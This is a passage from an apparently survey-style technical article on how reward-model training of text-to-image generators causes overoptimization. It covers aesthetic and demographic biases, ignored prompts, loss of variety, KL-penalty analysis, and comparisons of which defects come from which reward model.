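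Z-Image Turbo, a recent generator, then made a clean picture from the caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored the original photograph and the clean picture against the caption that included the effect. Only the photograph showed the effect, so it should have scored higher, but the clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for the look of degraded film, and about 8 for intentional blur and for extreme exposure.

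Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.90 would mean that people choose the clean picture 99.7% of the time. HPSv3's actual prediction is less extreme because it includes an estimated spread. No people compared these pairs, so the study doesn't show how many would have chosen the photograph. The two pictures also differ in more than the requested effect, because one is a real photograph and the other is generated.

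An earlier test in the same paper avoids that difference. Guo and colleagues took 300 captions of ordinary scenes and had a language model add requests for qualities that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting. Each generator drew one picture with the requests and one without them. Another AI model, whose judgments agreed well with human ratings, decided which picture fitted the request better. HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score in only 38.1% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 56.5% and PickScore in 85.1%. CLIP, which has no preference training, did so in 91.3%, so the requests were not too hard for a small network to understand. PickScore's result also shows that preference training doesn't always lower this rate as much as it did in the HPS models.

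The same bias appeared in DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP rewards. In about 64% of cases, adding the request for flaws did not make its picture fit the request any better. Its pictures for these prompts averaged 12.8 on HPSv3, compared with 9.1 for FLUX.1-dev, so they stayed polished even when the user had asked for flaws.

HPSv3 seems to reward a clean, conventional finish in both photographs and illustrations, rather than anything that looks like art. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, below most modern image generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

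### Training on what passes for a photograph

If preference scores don't measure realism, a generator can be trained on a reward that does. In RealGen, Ye and colleagues used detectors of AI-generated images as the reward. Forensic-Chat, which Pan and colleagues used to measure realism after they limited the velocity norm, checks for visible signs such as greasy skin or unnatural background blur. A second detector, OmniAID, checks for traces such as abnormal noise patterns. A picture gets a higher reward when the detectors rate it more likely to be real, and a CLIP-based score keeps it close to the prompt.

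They trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on these rewards and compared it with a version trained on preference scores. None of the measures in the table were part of the rewards. Effort is a third detector, and higher values mean it rates the pictures as more likely to be real. The last column shows how often GPT-5 judged a generated picture more realistic than a real photograph.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | Effort | GPT-5 realism rating | Chosen over a real photograph |
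|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |

Detector training did far better on every measure. The two preference rewards gave mixed results. Their pictures were slightly easier for the Effort detector to recognise as generated, which fits the cartoonish drift, but GPT-5 chose them over real photographs more often than it chose the base model's pictures. Preference training may fix some of the base model's most obvious faults while moving the overall style away from photography, so whether realism rises or falls depends on the measure.

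The detector-trained model's HPSv2.1 score rose from 31.2 to 31.9 (multiplied by 100), and its PickScore and HPSv3 barely changed. A generator's images can therefore look much more like photographs without losing the scores that preference training raises. The most photographic version added a language model that rewrites prompts, for instance by asking for small imperfections or a picture "shot on iPhone". GPT-5 could no longer reliably tell its images from real photographs, choosing the generated one as real 50.2% of the time, but HPSv2.1 fell to 28.2 and HPSv3 fell from 13.6 to 11.1.

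Two features of the experiment make it harder to attribute the gain to the detectors. Ye and colleagues first trained the generator in the ordinary way, mostly on real images, so some of the realism may come from that stage. The final judge was also an AI model. *PortraitGen* criticizes detectors as rewards more generally, because they separate real from generated pictures by low-level traces and don't focus on people. It instead puts real photographs into the GRPO groups, so that the generator's portraits are compared directly with them.

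*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) also replaces labels with real images, which its reward model learns to compare with generated or deliberately damaged versions. In a user study, people preferred the resulting generator to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 73.33% of the time for anime and the same for concept art, so learning from real images didn't spoil drawn styles. The identical percentages may mean there were few votes, since 22 out of 30 gives that figure.

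### Prettier faces

Faces provide the clearest sign that some of the drift starts with people's own judgments. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

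Among the real photographs alone, people still gave higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, whether they were asked to judge quality ($p = 0.0018$) or aesthetics ($p = 0.0006$). The effect was larger for aesthetics ($p = 0.028$). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their ranking may have influenced the rating. Still, the result fits the majority-taste view because the preference is real, but it also undermines that view because people who were asked about image quality were partly judging attractiveness.

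Several preference models show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken 40 facial features, one at a time, producing 16,000 images. The strength of the "attractive" edit correlated with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52), and no other feature correlated more strongly with any of the three. The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose annotators had instructions to judge prompt matching, fidelity and harmlessness instead of personal taste. An edit can change more than the intended feature, but attractiveness also correlated with HPSv3 scores on unedited photographs (0.35).

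Reward optimization then passes the bias on to the pictures. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore. They generated 5,000 pictures after each of three rounds of training, and attractiveness scores from a separate network tended to rise. The faces also became younger and more feminine, and the face generator often turned non-white faces white.

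The most direct conflict with a user's request came from a test using ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise to raise the reward score without changing the generator's weights. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and HPSv2.1 as the reward, the estimated attractiveness of pictures from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, although the pictures now showed the opposite of what the prompt asked for.

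Facial expressions can change as well as features. Guo and colleagues gave several generators 30 neutral scenes and asked for happy, sad, angry and fearful faces. BLIP then scored how well each face showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces, against 0.50 for FLUX.1-dev, but only 0.27 for angry ones, against 0.51. It also did worse than FLUX.1-dev on sadness and fear. HPSv3 showed the same tendency when scoring portraits edited to change only the emotion. When the prompt asked for an angry face, it scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time.

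Mannering and colleagues propose a correction to the score $S$ that uses the face's estimated attractiveness $A$:

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose the two coefficients so that the new score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the corrected scores, so it's unclear whether the correction would stop the drift.

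### Fewer kinds of people

The drift also affects the race and gender of the people depicted. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO on three fast generators with prompts for 15 occupations, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", that didn't mention race or gender. They first searched for starting noise that would produce, say, a Black female doctor from such a prompt. They then adjusted the noise for 100 rounds to raise a reward score and checked whether the person's appearance had changed.

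To classify appearance, they compared CLIP's representation of each picture with the average for people in the Chicago Face Database, who had reported their own race and gender. After optimization, 89.2% of non-white people were classified as white with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who were classified as white at the start almost always stayed that way. When the team lowered the score instead of raising it, people kept their original classification much more often.

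The classifier uses the same kind of network that HPS and CLIP scores are built on, so some changes in classification could come from shifts in CLIP's vectors that a viewer wouldn't notice. This can't easily explain the result for ImageReward, which is built on BLIP.

A second experiment scored pictures without any optimization, using sets designed to differ mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest on average, even with prompts such as "dishonest", so the advantage didn't come from matching a flattering description. For occupations, the scores tended to follow employment statistics, with higher scores for men in jobs that men mostly hold and for women in jobs that women mostly hold. The pattern may therefore partly reflect which pictures are common in the training data, as well as the annotators' taste.

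Whether women in the images become men or men become women depends on the reward model and the prompt. With occupation prompts, more than 39% of women became men under ImageReward and more than 26% under CLIP. Mannering and colleagues tested 300 portraits and found that 61 faces changed from male to female under HPSv2.1, while 3 changed from female to male.

Optimizing on PickScore also added sexual content that nobody had requested. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts for full-length photographs of people doing ordinary things, such as riding a bike or holding a book. After optimization, the share of pictures that a classifier marked as unsuitable for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore may favour such pictures because its training data came from a public web application.

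## Why does the generator ignore the prompt and repeat one image?

After long training on some rewards, a generator goes beyond repeating one type of face and draws almost the same picture whether the prompt asks for a cat, a tiger or a frog. This combines three failures that can occur separately and have different causes: the requested subject is missing, the picture leaves out details of the prompt, and different prompts or starting noises give nearly the same result.

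If the prompt is "a pencil sketch of two frogs", a picture of a tiger has the wrong subject, and a glossy painting of one frog has the wrong medium and count. An object detector or a checklist of questions can catch these faults in a single picture, but repetition shows up only when someone compares several. A generator could pass every test of prompt matching by drawing the same flawless sketch from 100 different starting noises, or pass every test of variety by drawing 100 different animals.

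### The 45 animals

In the clearest case, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals, taken from the original DDPO experiments. Training ran for 250 epochs with 512 scored images in each, or 128,000 in total. They then generated 64 images per prompt and also scored them with HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt as input and were not used in training.

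They compared DDPO with their own method, PRDP, which penalises departures from the base model. For any two images made from the same prompt, PRDP trains the generator until the difference in their log-probabilities, measured relative to the base model, equals the difference in their scores divided by a penalty weight. A larger weight keeps the generator closer to the base model.

| Model | Penalty weight | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
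|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | – | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | none | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP | 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP | 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP | 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score by about 4 points, to near the top of the 1-to-10 scale, while HPSv2 and PickScore both fell. According to the supplement to *PRDP*, the model ignored the text and generated similar images for all prompts.

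PickScore drops by 0.0166. Other studies report this score multiplied by 100, which makes the gap 1.66. For a gap of that size, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the base model's picture about 84% of the time.

PRDP with a weight of 0.1 reached an even higher aesthetic score and had the same fault. With a weight of 10, the aesthetic score still rose by about 2 points, and the other two scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, ended slightly above the base model's. Those two scores also depend on how attractive a picture is, so their small gains could hide some loss of prompt matching. Deng and colleagues judged the repetition from sample pictures and did not measure variety.

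Overoptimization is different from a training run that breaks down. Deng and colleagues also saw breakdowns. When they removed PRDP's limit on the size of each update, the pictures soon turned into meaningless noise, and DDPO failed to raise HPSv2 steadily on more than 100,000 prompts. In the animal experiment, the trained score rose as intended, so the training worked but the score was a flawed target.

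### A score that never sees the prompt

If the generator draws picture $x$ for prompt $c$ with probability $p(x|c)$, training on the aesthetic score maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot|c)}\big[\,r(x)\,\big]$$

The reward $r(x)$ depends on the image $x$ but not on the prompt $c$. If the best tiger the generator can draw scores 9.7 and the best frog scores 9.2, drawing the tiger for the prompt "frog" raises the reward by 0.5, and no other term in the objective offsets that gain. DDPO compares each image with others generated from the same prompt, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the tiger still scores highest among the images generated for "frog".

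A reward that doesn't depend on the prompt neither penalizes nor rewards ignoring it. If the best frog image scored as high as the best tiger image, a generator could reach the maximum while drawing the right animal each time. But one network serves all the prompts, so an update that raises the reward on one prompt tends to affect images for the others. Clark and colleagues found that a style learned from only 45 animal prompts, with HPSv2 as the reward, carried over to other subjects.

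They also saw a generator follow prompts less closely under a reward unrelated to beauty. When they trained it to make pictures that JPEG compresses badly, overoptimization filled the pictures with strong fine texture and destroyed much of their meaning, and one octopus had more than eight arms.

### When the score does read the prompt

With a reward $r(x,c)$ that depends on the prompt, a picture of a tiger can score well for "tiger" and badly for "frog". Deng and colleagues trained on the same animals with HPSv2 as the reward and then with PickScore, using prompts of the form "A painting of a deer". DDPO raised HPSv2 from 0.2855 to 0.3398 and PickScore from 0.2179 to 0.2664, and the team reported better pictures in both cases. These runs used 51,200 pictures, fewer than half as many as the aesthetic run, so they don't show what much longer training would do.

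Such rewards can even improve prompt matching. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the base model drew what was asked less than half the time, and the fine-tuned model almost always did. But the fine-tuned model sometimes drew the right subject in the wrong style, adding rich detail when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

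Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found a similar loss on a larger scale. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT, once on PickScore and once on HPSv2. Without a penalty, the fine-tuned models consistently had lower CLIP scores than their base models, even though both rewards take the prompt as input. One reason was that pictures looked cartoonish even when the prompt included the word "photo".

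CLIP scores are an imperfect test of prompt accuracy because they also drop when an image contains correct but unrequested detail. Still, a reward that takes the prompt as input doesn't guarantee that the generator will follow the prompt, since the HPSv3 and CLIP runs that lost prompt accuracy used such rewards.

Training on PickScore also made SDXL's pictures less varied. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", Jena and colleagues generated six pictures from different starting noises. The original model varied the pose and background, but the trained model's six pictures were nearly alike, though they still showed what the prompt asked for.

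### Is the reward to blame, or the objective?

Researchers disagree about why the pictures converge. Clark and colleagues found that training on the aesthetic reward first improved the animal pictures, then made them converge on very similar high-scoring images. They attributed this to flaws in existing rewards and argued that a faster training method helps by exposing those flaws sooner. Kim and Sim made a related argument about picture quality, tracing reward hacking to unstable reward gradients.

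Clark and colleagues tried two ways to restore variety. They disabled a random share of the aesthetic predictor's units, up to 95%, so that the generator couldn't rely on any fixed quirk, but the pictures still came out nearly identical. They also added a bonus for differences between pictures in the same training batch, measured either as plain distance or with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look. A large LPIPS bonus increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylised.

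Jena and colleagues argue that collapse would occur with any reward, however good, because training maximises the average score. For a fixed prompt, the average can never exceed the highest score available:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\,r(x,c)\,\big] \;\le\; \max_x\, r(x,c)$$

A generator's average score reaches the highest possible value only if it always draws a top-scoring picture. If only one picture has the top score, the ideal generator draws it every time, whatever the starting noise.

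The argument also explains why the dropout experiment failed. Averaging a reward over random choices of disabled units gives another fixed reward, $\tilde r(x)$, with its own highest-scoring picture. The proof doesn't cover the batch bonus, which depends on how pictures compare with each other. The bonus's failure has to do with its particular form and weight.

The proof works only if a single picture has the highest score. Jena and colleagues assume this, noting that if several pictures tied, any mixture of them would be optimal. The assumption is reasonable for learned reward models, which almost never give two pictures exactly the same score, but it may not hold for an ideal reward, which could score all excellent sketches of two frogs equally.

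Even an ideal reward would allow variety without encouraging it. A generator that repeated one excellent sketch would earn the same average reward as one that drew a thousand different, equally good sketches, so training would not favour the second. A better score for individual pictures can't fix this, because variety is a property of the whole set.

The two explanations therefore account for different parts of the animal result. The frogs are missing because the reward doesn't take the prompt as an input, and adding that input would largely fix the problem. Images repeat across starting noises because training maximises an average of separate scores. Jena and colleagues' proof treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict that a cat and a frog will look alike unless the reward also leaves out the prompt.

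Their result also describes an ideal endpoint for a generator that can produce any distribution of pictures. It doesn't show how long reaching that endpoint would take, and a real network may never get there, although Jena and colleagues saw severe collapse even when they trained only a small add-on to the network's weights. The surviving picture also isn't necessarily bad. If the score ranked pictures perfectly, it would be the best one, and average picture quality would never fall. The loss of variety would still matter to a user who generates four candidates and wants a real choice, or who wants something other than the most popular composition.

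### How a penalty preserves variety

The usual defence is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write $q$ for the base model's distribution of pictures for a prompt, $p$ for the fine-tuned model's, and $k$ for the penalty weight. Training then maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; k\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

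Since $r(x) = k\log e^{r(x)/k}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(p) = -k\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)\,e^{r(x)/k}}$$

Now define a new distribution by rescaling the denominator so that its probabilities add up to 1:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(x)\,e^{r(x)/k}, \qquad Z = \sum_x q(x)\,e^{r(x)/k}$$

Substituting this gives $J(p) = k\log Z - k\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. It is the base model's distribution with each picture's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The supplement to *PRDP* proves the same result for the whole sequence of denoising steps, and adding up the probabilities of all sequences that end in the same picture gives the formula above.

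Suppose one picture has a probability of 1% under the base model and scores 1 point higher than all the others, which score the same. Its probability under the optimum is

$$p^* = \frac{0.01\,e^{1/k}}{0.01\,e^{1/k} + 0.99}$$

| Penalty weight $k$ | Probability of the favoured picture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

When the weight $k$ is 1, the generator produces the favoured image slightly more often than before, but when $k$ is 0.1, it produces almost nothing else. Most of this change happens within a fivefold range of $k$, so setting the weight slightly too low may remove nearly all variety.

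A penalty weight that works for one model or method may be useless for another. Jena and colleagues tested weights from 0.1 to 50 with DRaFT. SDXL produced high-quality images at 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours of training.

The weights in the animal table can't go straight into the formula either, because the code published with *PRDP* averages the log-probability ratio over the 50 generation steps, while the derivation sums it. A listed weight of 10 therefore corresponds to at most $k = 0.2$, and a weight of 0.1 to at most 0.002. This makes it less surprising that the aesthetic score rose by 2 points under what looked like a heavy penalty.

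The exponential factor amplifies the reward's mistakes as readily as its sound judgements. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write the optimum as a ratio between two pictures:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{k}\right)$$

If the base model draws two pictures equally often and the reward wrongly scores the worse one 0.3 higher, the worse one becomes about 20 times as likely as the better one at $k = 0.1$. The penalty limits the effect of such errors, but it also holds back good pictures that the base model rarely draws. Two pictures with equal scores keep their original relative likelihood, even if one was rare only because the base model was poor at drawing it.

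### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

He and colleagues try to avoid that drawback by penalizing only about 10% of the pictures in each batch, the ones whose scores look least trustworthy. To find them, they compare the share of the batch that a picture beats on the trained reward with the shares it beats on two other rewards, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose a picture beats 90% of the batch on the trained reward but only 20% and 40% on the other two, an average of 30%. Its uncertainty is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, which would probably bring it under the penalty. This method catches pictures that exploit a quirk of one reward, but it misses faults that all three rewards share, and the aesthetic predictor can't detect that a pretty picture shows the wrong animal.

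They also replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't tie it to an outdated starting point. The formula shows a risk in doing so. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, and the penalty covers every picture, then after $n$ rounds the distribution is

$$p_n(x) \;\propto\; q(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/k}$$

Ten rounds at $k = 1$ have the same effect as one round at $k = 0.1$, raising the probability of a picture that started at 1% to 99.6%. GARDO's partial penalty doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, but a moving reference can't preserve variety by itself.

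GARDO therefore includes a separate step to encourage variety. It enlarges the training signal for pictures unlike the others by multiplying it, but only when that signal is positive, meaning the picture scored above average. Multiplying a negative signal would punish a picture more for being unusual.

He and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on clusters of points instead of pictures, with a high reward for several separate clusters. DDPO barely raised the reward with a large penalty and collapsed with a small one. Only training with the variety measure reached all the high-reward clusters, including a central one that the pretrained model rarely produced. The example shows how the trade-off works, but clusters of points are far simpler than pictures. On image generators, they report more variety and less reward hacking with several rewards, without slower learning.

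*TMPO* (2026) also attributes this problem, which it calls visual mode collapse, to the training objective. It argues that methods such as GRPO favor the highest-reward paths from noise to image instead of covering all the reasonable ones. Its own objective is meant to cover the range of good images, since many layouts and scenes can fit one prompt.

### Measuring lost variety

FID, the distance to a reference set, is the most common measure, but it doesn't separate variety from style. A generator that drew scenes as varied as the base model's, all in a warmer tone, would get a worse FID. Jena and colleagues therefore proposed a spectral distance. They turn each picture into a vector of features and find the main directions in which a set of vectors varies. The variances along those directions, sorted by size, are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ for the base model and $\lambda'_1, \lambda'_2,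 \dots$ for the fine-tuned one. The distance is

$$\sum_i \left(\lambda_i - \lambda'_i\right)^2$$

If the base model's variances are 4 and 1 and the fine-tuned model's are 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is $12.96 + 0.81 = 13.77$. A shift in average style alone gives a distance of zero. The distance also doesn't depend on which features vary, so it would be zero for a generator that replaced variation in pose with equal variation in background.

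One way to restore variety needs no retraining. The sampler follows the base model's prediction in the early steps and gradually switches to the fine-tuned model's. Because the early steps settle the composition, the pictures already differ before the fine-tuned model adds its finish. In tests on 50 pictures for each of 40 complex prompts, this usually kept more of the reward at a given level of variety than a KL penalty or scaling down the fine-tuned weights. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the mixed sampler to plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality. Prompt matching improved little, as expected when the early steps are left to the base model.

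In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained SiT, a model that generates images of ImageNet categories, on ImageReward until the score stopped rising. They used prompts such as "an image of" followed by the category name. FID worsened from 8.30 to 34.26, whereas the same kind of model had an FID of 17.20 after 400,000 of the 7 million steps in its original training. The reward-trained model's pictures lost variety and gained odd rainbow patterns. Both changes affect FID, so the increase doesn't show how much of the damage was repetition.

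Their alternative scores a picture by what it contributes to a set. They generate 5,000 pictures, replace 50 with new ones from the same categories, and compute the FID of the altered set against real images:

$$R(\text{new pictures}) = -\,\mathrm{FID}\big(\text{altered set},\ \text{real images}\big)$$

If the 50 new pictures are near-copies of each other, the set becomes less varied and the reward falls. The proof that collapse is inevitable no longer applies, because the reward depends on the other pictures in the set.

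After 450 training steps, this reward had lowered FID from 8.30 to 5.77. FID was also the training target, but a similar distance based on a different network, DINOv2, fell too, from 230.39 to 164.88. The gains mostly disappeared when Li, Xu and colleagues generated images without random noise between steps, as many users do. They tested category names instead of full text prompts, so their results don't show whether the method can keep variety while the generator follows a detailed request.

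## Which defects come from which reward model?

Repetition comes partly from the training objective, whichever reward model is used. Papers usually attribute the other defects to a particular reward model, such as overly vivid pictures to HPSv2 or overly smooth ones to PickScore. If such claims held in general, a developer could predict the defect from the choice of reward model and correct for it in advance. But few experiments have changed only the reward model, and some of the claims contradict each other.

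### The defects reported for each reward

In the table, "measured" means that researchers counted or scored the effect, sometimes with an AI judge. "Impression" means that they described what they saw in sample pictures. An unreported cell is one that none of these studies covers.

| Reward | Colour and light | Detail | Structure | Style | Prompt fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic | Unreported | Unreported | Measured by Hong and colleagues: flawed picture scored higher in 118 of 202 pairs | Impression of Clark and colleagues: near-identical pictures | Impression of Deng and colleagues: prompt ignored |
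| CLIPScore | Impression reported by Shen and colleagues: underexposed | Measured by Ba and colleagues: less, in a run that collapsed | Unreported | Unreported | Measured by Ba and colleagues: GenEval from 0.69 to 0.13, same run |
| ImageReward | Measured by Beltran-Velez and colleagues: brighter and whiter | Impression of Zhang and colleagues: high-frequency noise | Measured by Hong and colleagues: clean picture scored higher in 133 of 202 pairs | Unreported | Unreported |
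| PickScore | Measured by Pan and colleagues: more contrast. Measured in *Follow-Your-Preference++*: dimmer and more muted than under HPSv2 | Impression of Shen and colleagues: too smooth | Unreported | Impression of Ye and colleagues: cartoonish | Measured by Ban and colleagues: down 1.1% on FLUX.1-dev |
| HPSv2 and 2.1 | Measured in *Follow-Your-Preference++*: brighter and more vivid than under PickScore | Measured in *Follow-Your-Preference++*: busier scenes than under PickScore | Measured by Hong and colleagues: no better than chance (108 of 202) | Measured by Shen and colleagues: fewer top grades for realism under most methods | Measured by Shen and colleagues: GenEval from 0.678 to 0.585 under DanceGRPO |
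| HPSv3 | Impression of Ma, Li and colleagues: severe oversaturation | Impression of Ma, Li and colleagues: high-frequency artifacts | Unreported | Measured by Guo and colleagues: clean pictures outscore the imperfect photographs requested | Measured by Ban and colleagues: down 14% on SD3.5 Medium |
| Object detectors | Unreported | Impression of Hong and colleagues: plain scenes | Measured by Hong and colleagues: tie in 143 of 202 pairs | Impression of Hong and colleagues: centred on objects | Measured by Hong and colleagues: up |
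| Vision-language judges | Impression of Hong and colleagues: less saturated when the question is about artifacts | Impression of Hong and colleagues: plain scenes | Measured by Hong and colleagues: ORM ties in 149 of 202 pairs, ArtifactReward picks the clean picture in 161 | Impression of Hong and colleagues: centred on objects | Measured by Ban and colleagues: up 8% on SD3.5 Medium, 6.8% on FLUX.1-dev |

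Only 18 of the 40 cells contain a measurement. All five measurements of structure come from one test on fixed pairs of pictures, which can show whether a reward penalises malformed objects but not whether training on it produces them. The entries for HPSv2 on colour and detail compare it with PickScore, not with an untrained generator. Several cells describe one generator and one training method, so they may not apply to others.

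### One generator, four training rewards

Hong and colleagues compared rewards while keeping nearly everything else the same. They trained Janus-Pro on the same prompts with four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the vision-language judge ORM, and HPS combined with the detector. Each run made three passes through the data, or about 3,000 steps, but the researchers plotted only the first 1,200 steps for HPS.

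Of the eight scores tracked during training, four (HPS, PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and DeQA) mainly rate how a picture looks, three (Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore) rate how well it matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward rates both. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt.

Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but clearly lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the trained score and lowered the HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains.

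The sample pictures matched this split. Training on HPS made them oversaturated, even when the detector was added, and HPS alone also made objects less faithful and less well placed. Training on the detector or ORM produced simpler, less varied scenes centered on the named objects, probably because a detector's score depends on finding those objects. A large cow in an empty field is easy to detect, and adding detail to the field doesn't raise the score.

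Hong and colleagues describe the falling scores as reward hacking, but reward models have their own biases, so a lower score from one doesn't always mean lower quality. If HPS gives vivid pictures higher scores, a plain but accurate picture will score low on HPS without being worse. Two of GPT-4o's ratings from the WISE benchmark are a more independent measure.

| Training reward | Prompt consistency, 1B | Prompt consistency, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B | Aesthetics, 7B |
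|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.379 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.416 | 0.612 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.445 | 0.440 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.442 | 0.506 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.478 | 0.596 | 0.676 |

HPS training made the small model's pictures more consistent with their prompts on WISE, even though the detector and ORM scores fell. This can happen because WISE tests knowledge more than layout. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and a picture of mooncakes succeeds wherever they are on the table. HPS training made the large model's pictures slightly less consistent on WISE. On a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, HPS training left the small model's text matching almost unchanged, at 0.507 against 0.506 for the base model, while training with the detector raised it to 0.537.

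The plain scenes produced after detector training were not necessarily unattractive. GPT-4o rated the small model's images higher for aesthetics after this training, and its ratings of the large model's images hardly changed. Hong and colleagues' results support a link between HPS and strong colour, and between detectors and simple scenes. The claim that HPS damages composition holds for object placement, but much less clearly for the picture's content.

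### Nine rewards and two inpainting models

*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), the first version of *Follow-Your-Preference++*, made a larger comparison using inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of a picture to match its surroundings and a prompt. It trained two inpainting models, the diffusion model BrushNet and the flow model FLUX.1 Fill, with nine rewards.

The inpainting model produced 16 candidates for each masked picture and prompt. The reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became the preferred and rejected pictures for DPO. The learning rate and number of steps were the same for every reward. Random pairs served as a control, since training on them should teach nothing useful.

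GPT-4 then scored the results out of 100, with 40 points for appearance, 30 for structure and 30 for prompt matching. As a check, volunteers compared 500 pairs of inpainted pictures. GPT-4's choices matched theirs 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. The scores below are for the BrushBench test set.

| Reward used to pick the pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
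| None (untrained) | 79.39 | 83.94 |
| Random pairs | 79.18 | 83.52 |
| CLIPScore | 79.66 | 83.94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 81.60 | 83.95 |
| ImageReward | 80.34 | 84.18 |
| PickScore | 82.73 | 84.19 |
| HPSv2 | 79.91 | 84.70 |
| VQAScore | 78.88 | 83.85 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.33 | 83.95 |
| Perception Encoder | 80.28 | 84.02 |
| HPSv3 | 80.62 | 84.62 |

PickScore was the best of nine rewards for BrushNet, and HPSv2 came seventh. For FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 came first. The study attributes this difference to how each model's images looked before reward training. BrushNet's were already vibrant, so training with HPSv2 made them too bright, with fussy detail and unnatural colour. FLUX.1 Fill's were plainer, so the same training improved them.

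The evidence for the reversal is much stronger for BrushNet than for FLUX.1 Fill. *Follow-Your-Preference++*, the 2026 extension, reports a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for GPT-4's scores on each untrained model. PickScore's lead of 2.8 points on BrushNet is about seven times that. HPSv2's lead on FLUX.1 Fill is only 0.5 points, and the scores for all nine rewards on that model are within about two standard deviations of each other.

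HPSv2 also shows why one reward model is a poor check on another. As the training data grew, the models trained on HPSv2 kept scoring higher on the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, but GPT-4's ratings of them fell sharply in the later stages. The study suggests that these reward models share some biases, so they can all give high scores to images with the same defect.

### Brightness, composition and colour

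The 2025 version relied only on sample pictures to describe the colour biases. In the 2026 extension, GPT-4 also graded brightness, composition and colour. Higher grades mean brighter light, more complex composition and more vivid colour. "Ensemble" ranks the candidates under each of the nine rewards and averages the ranks.

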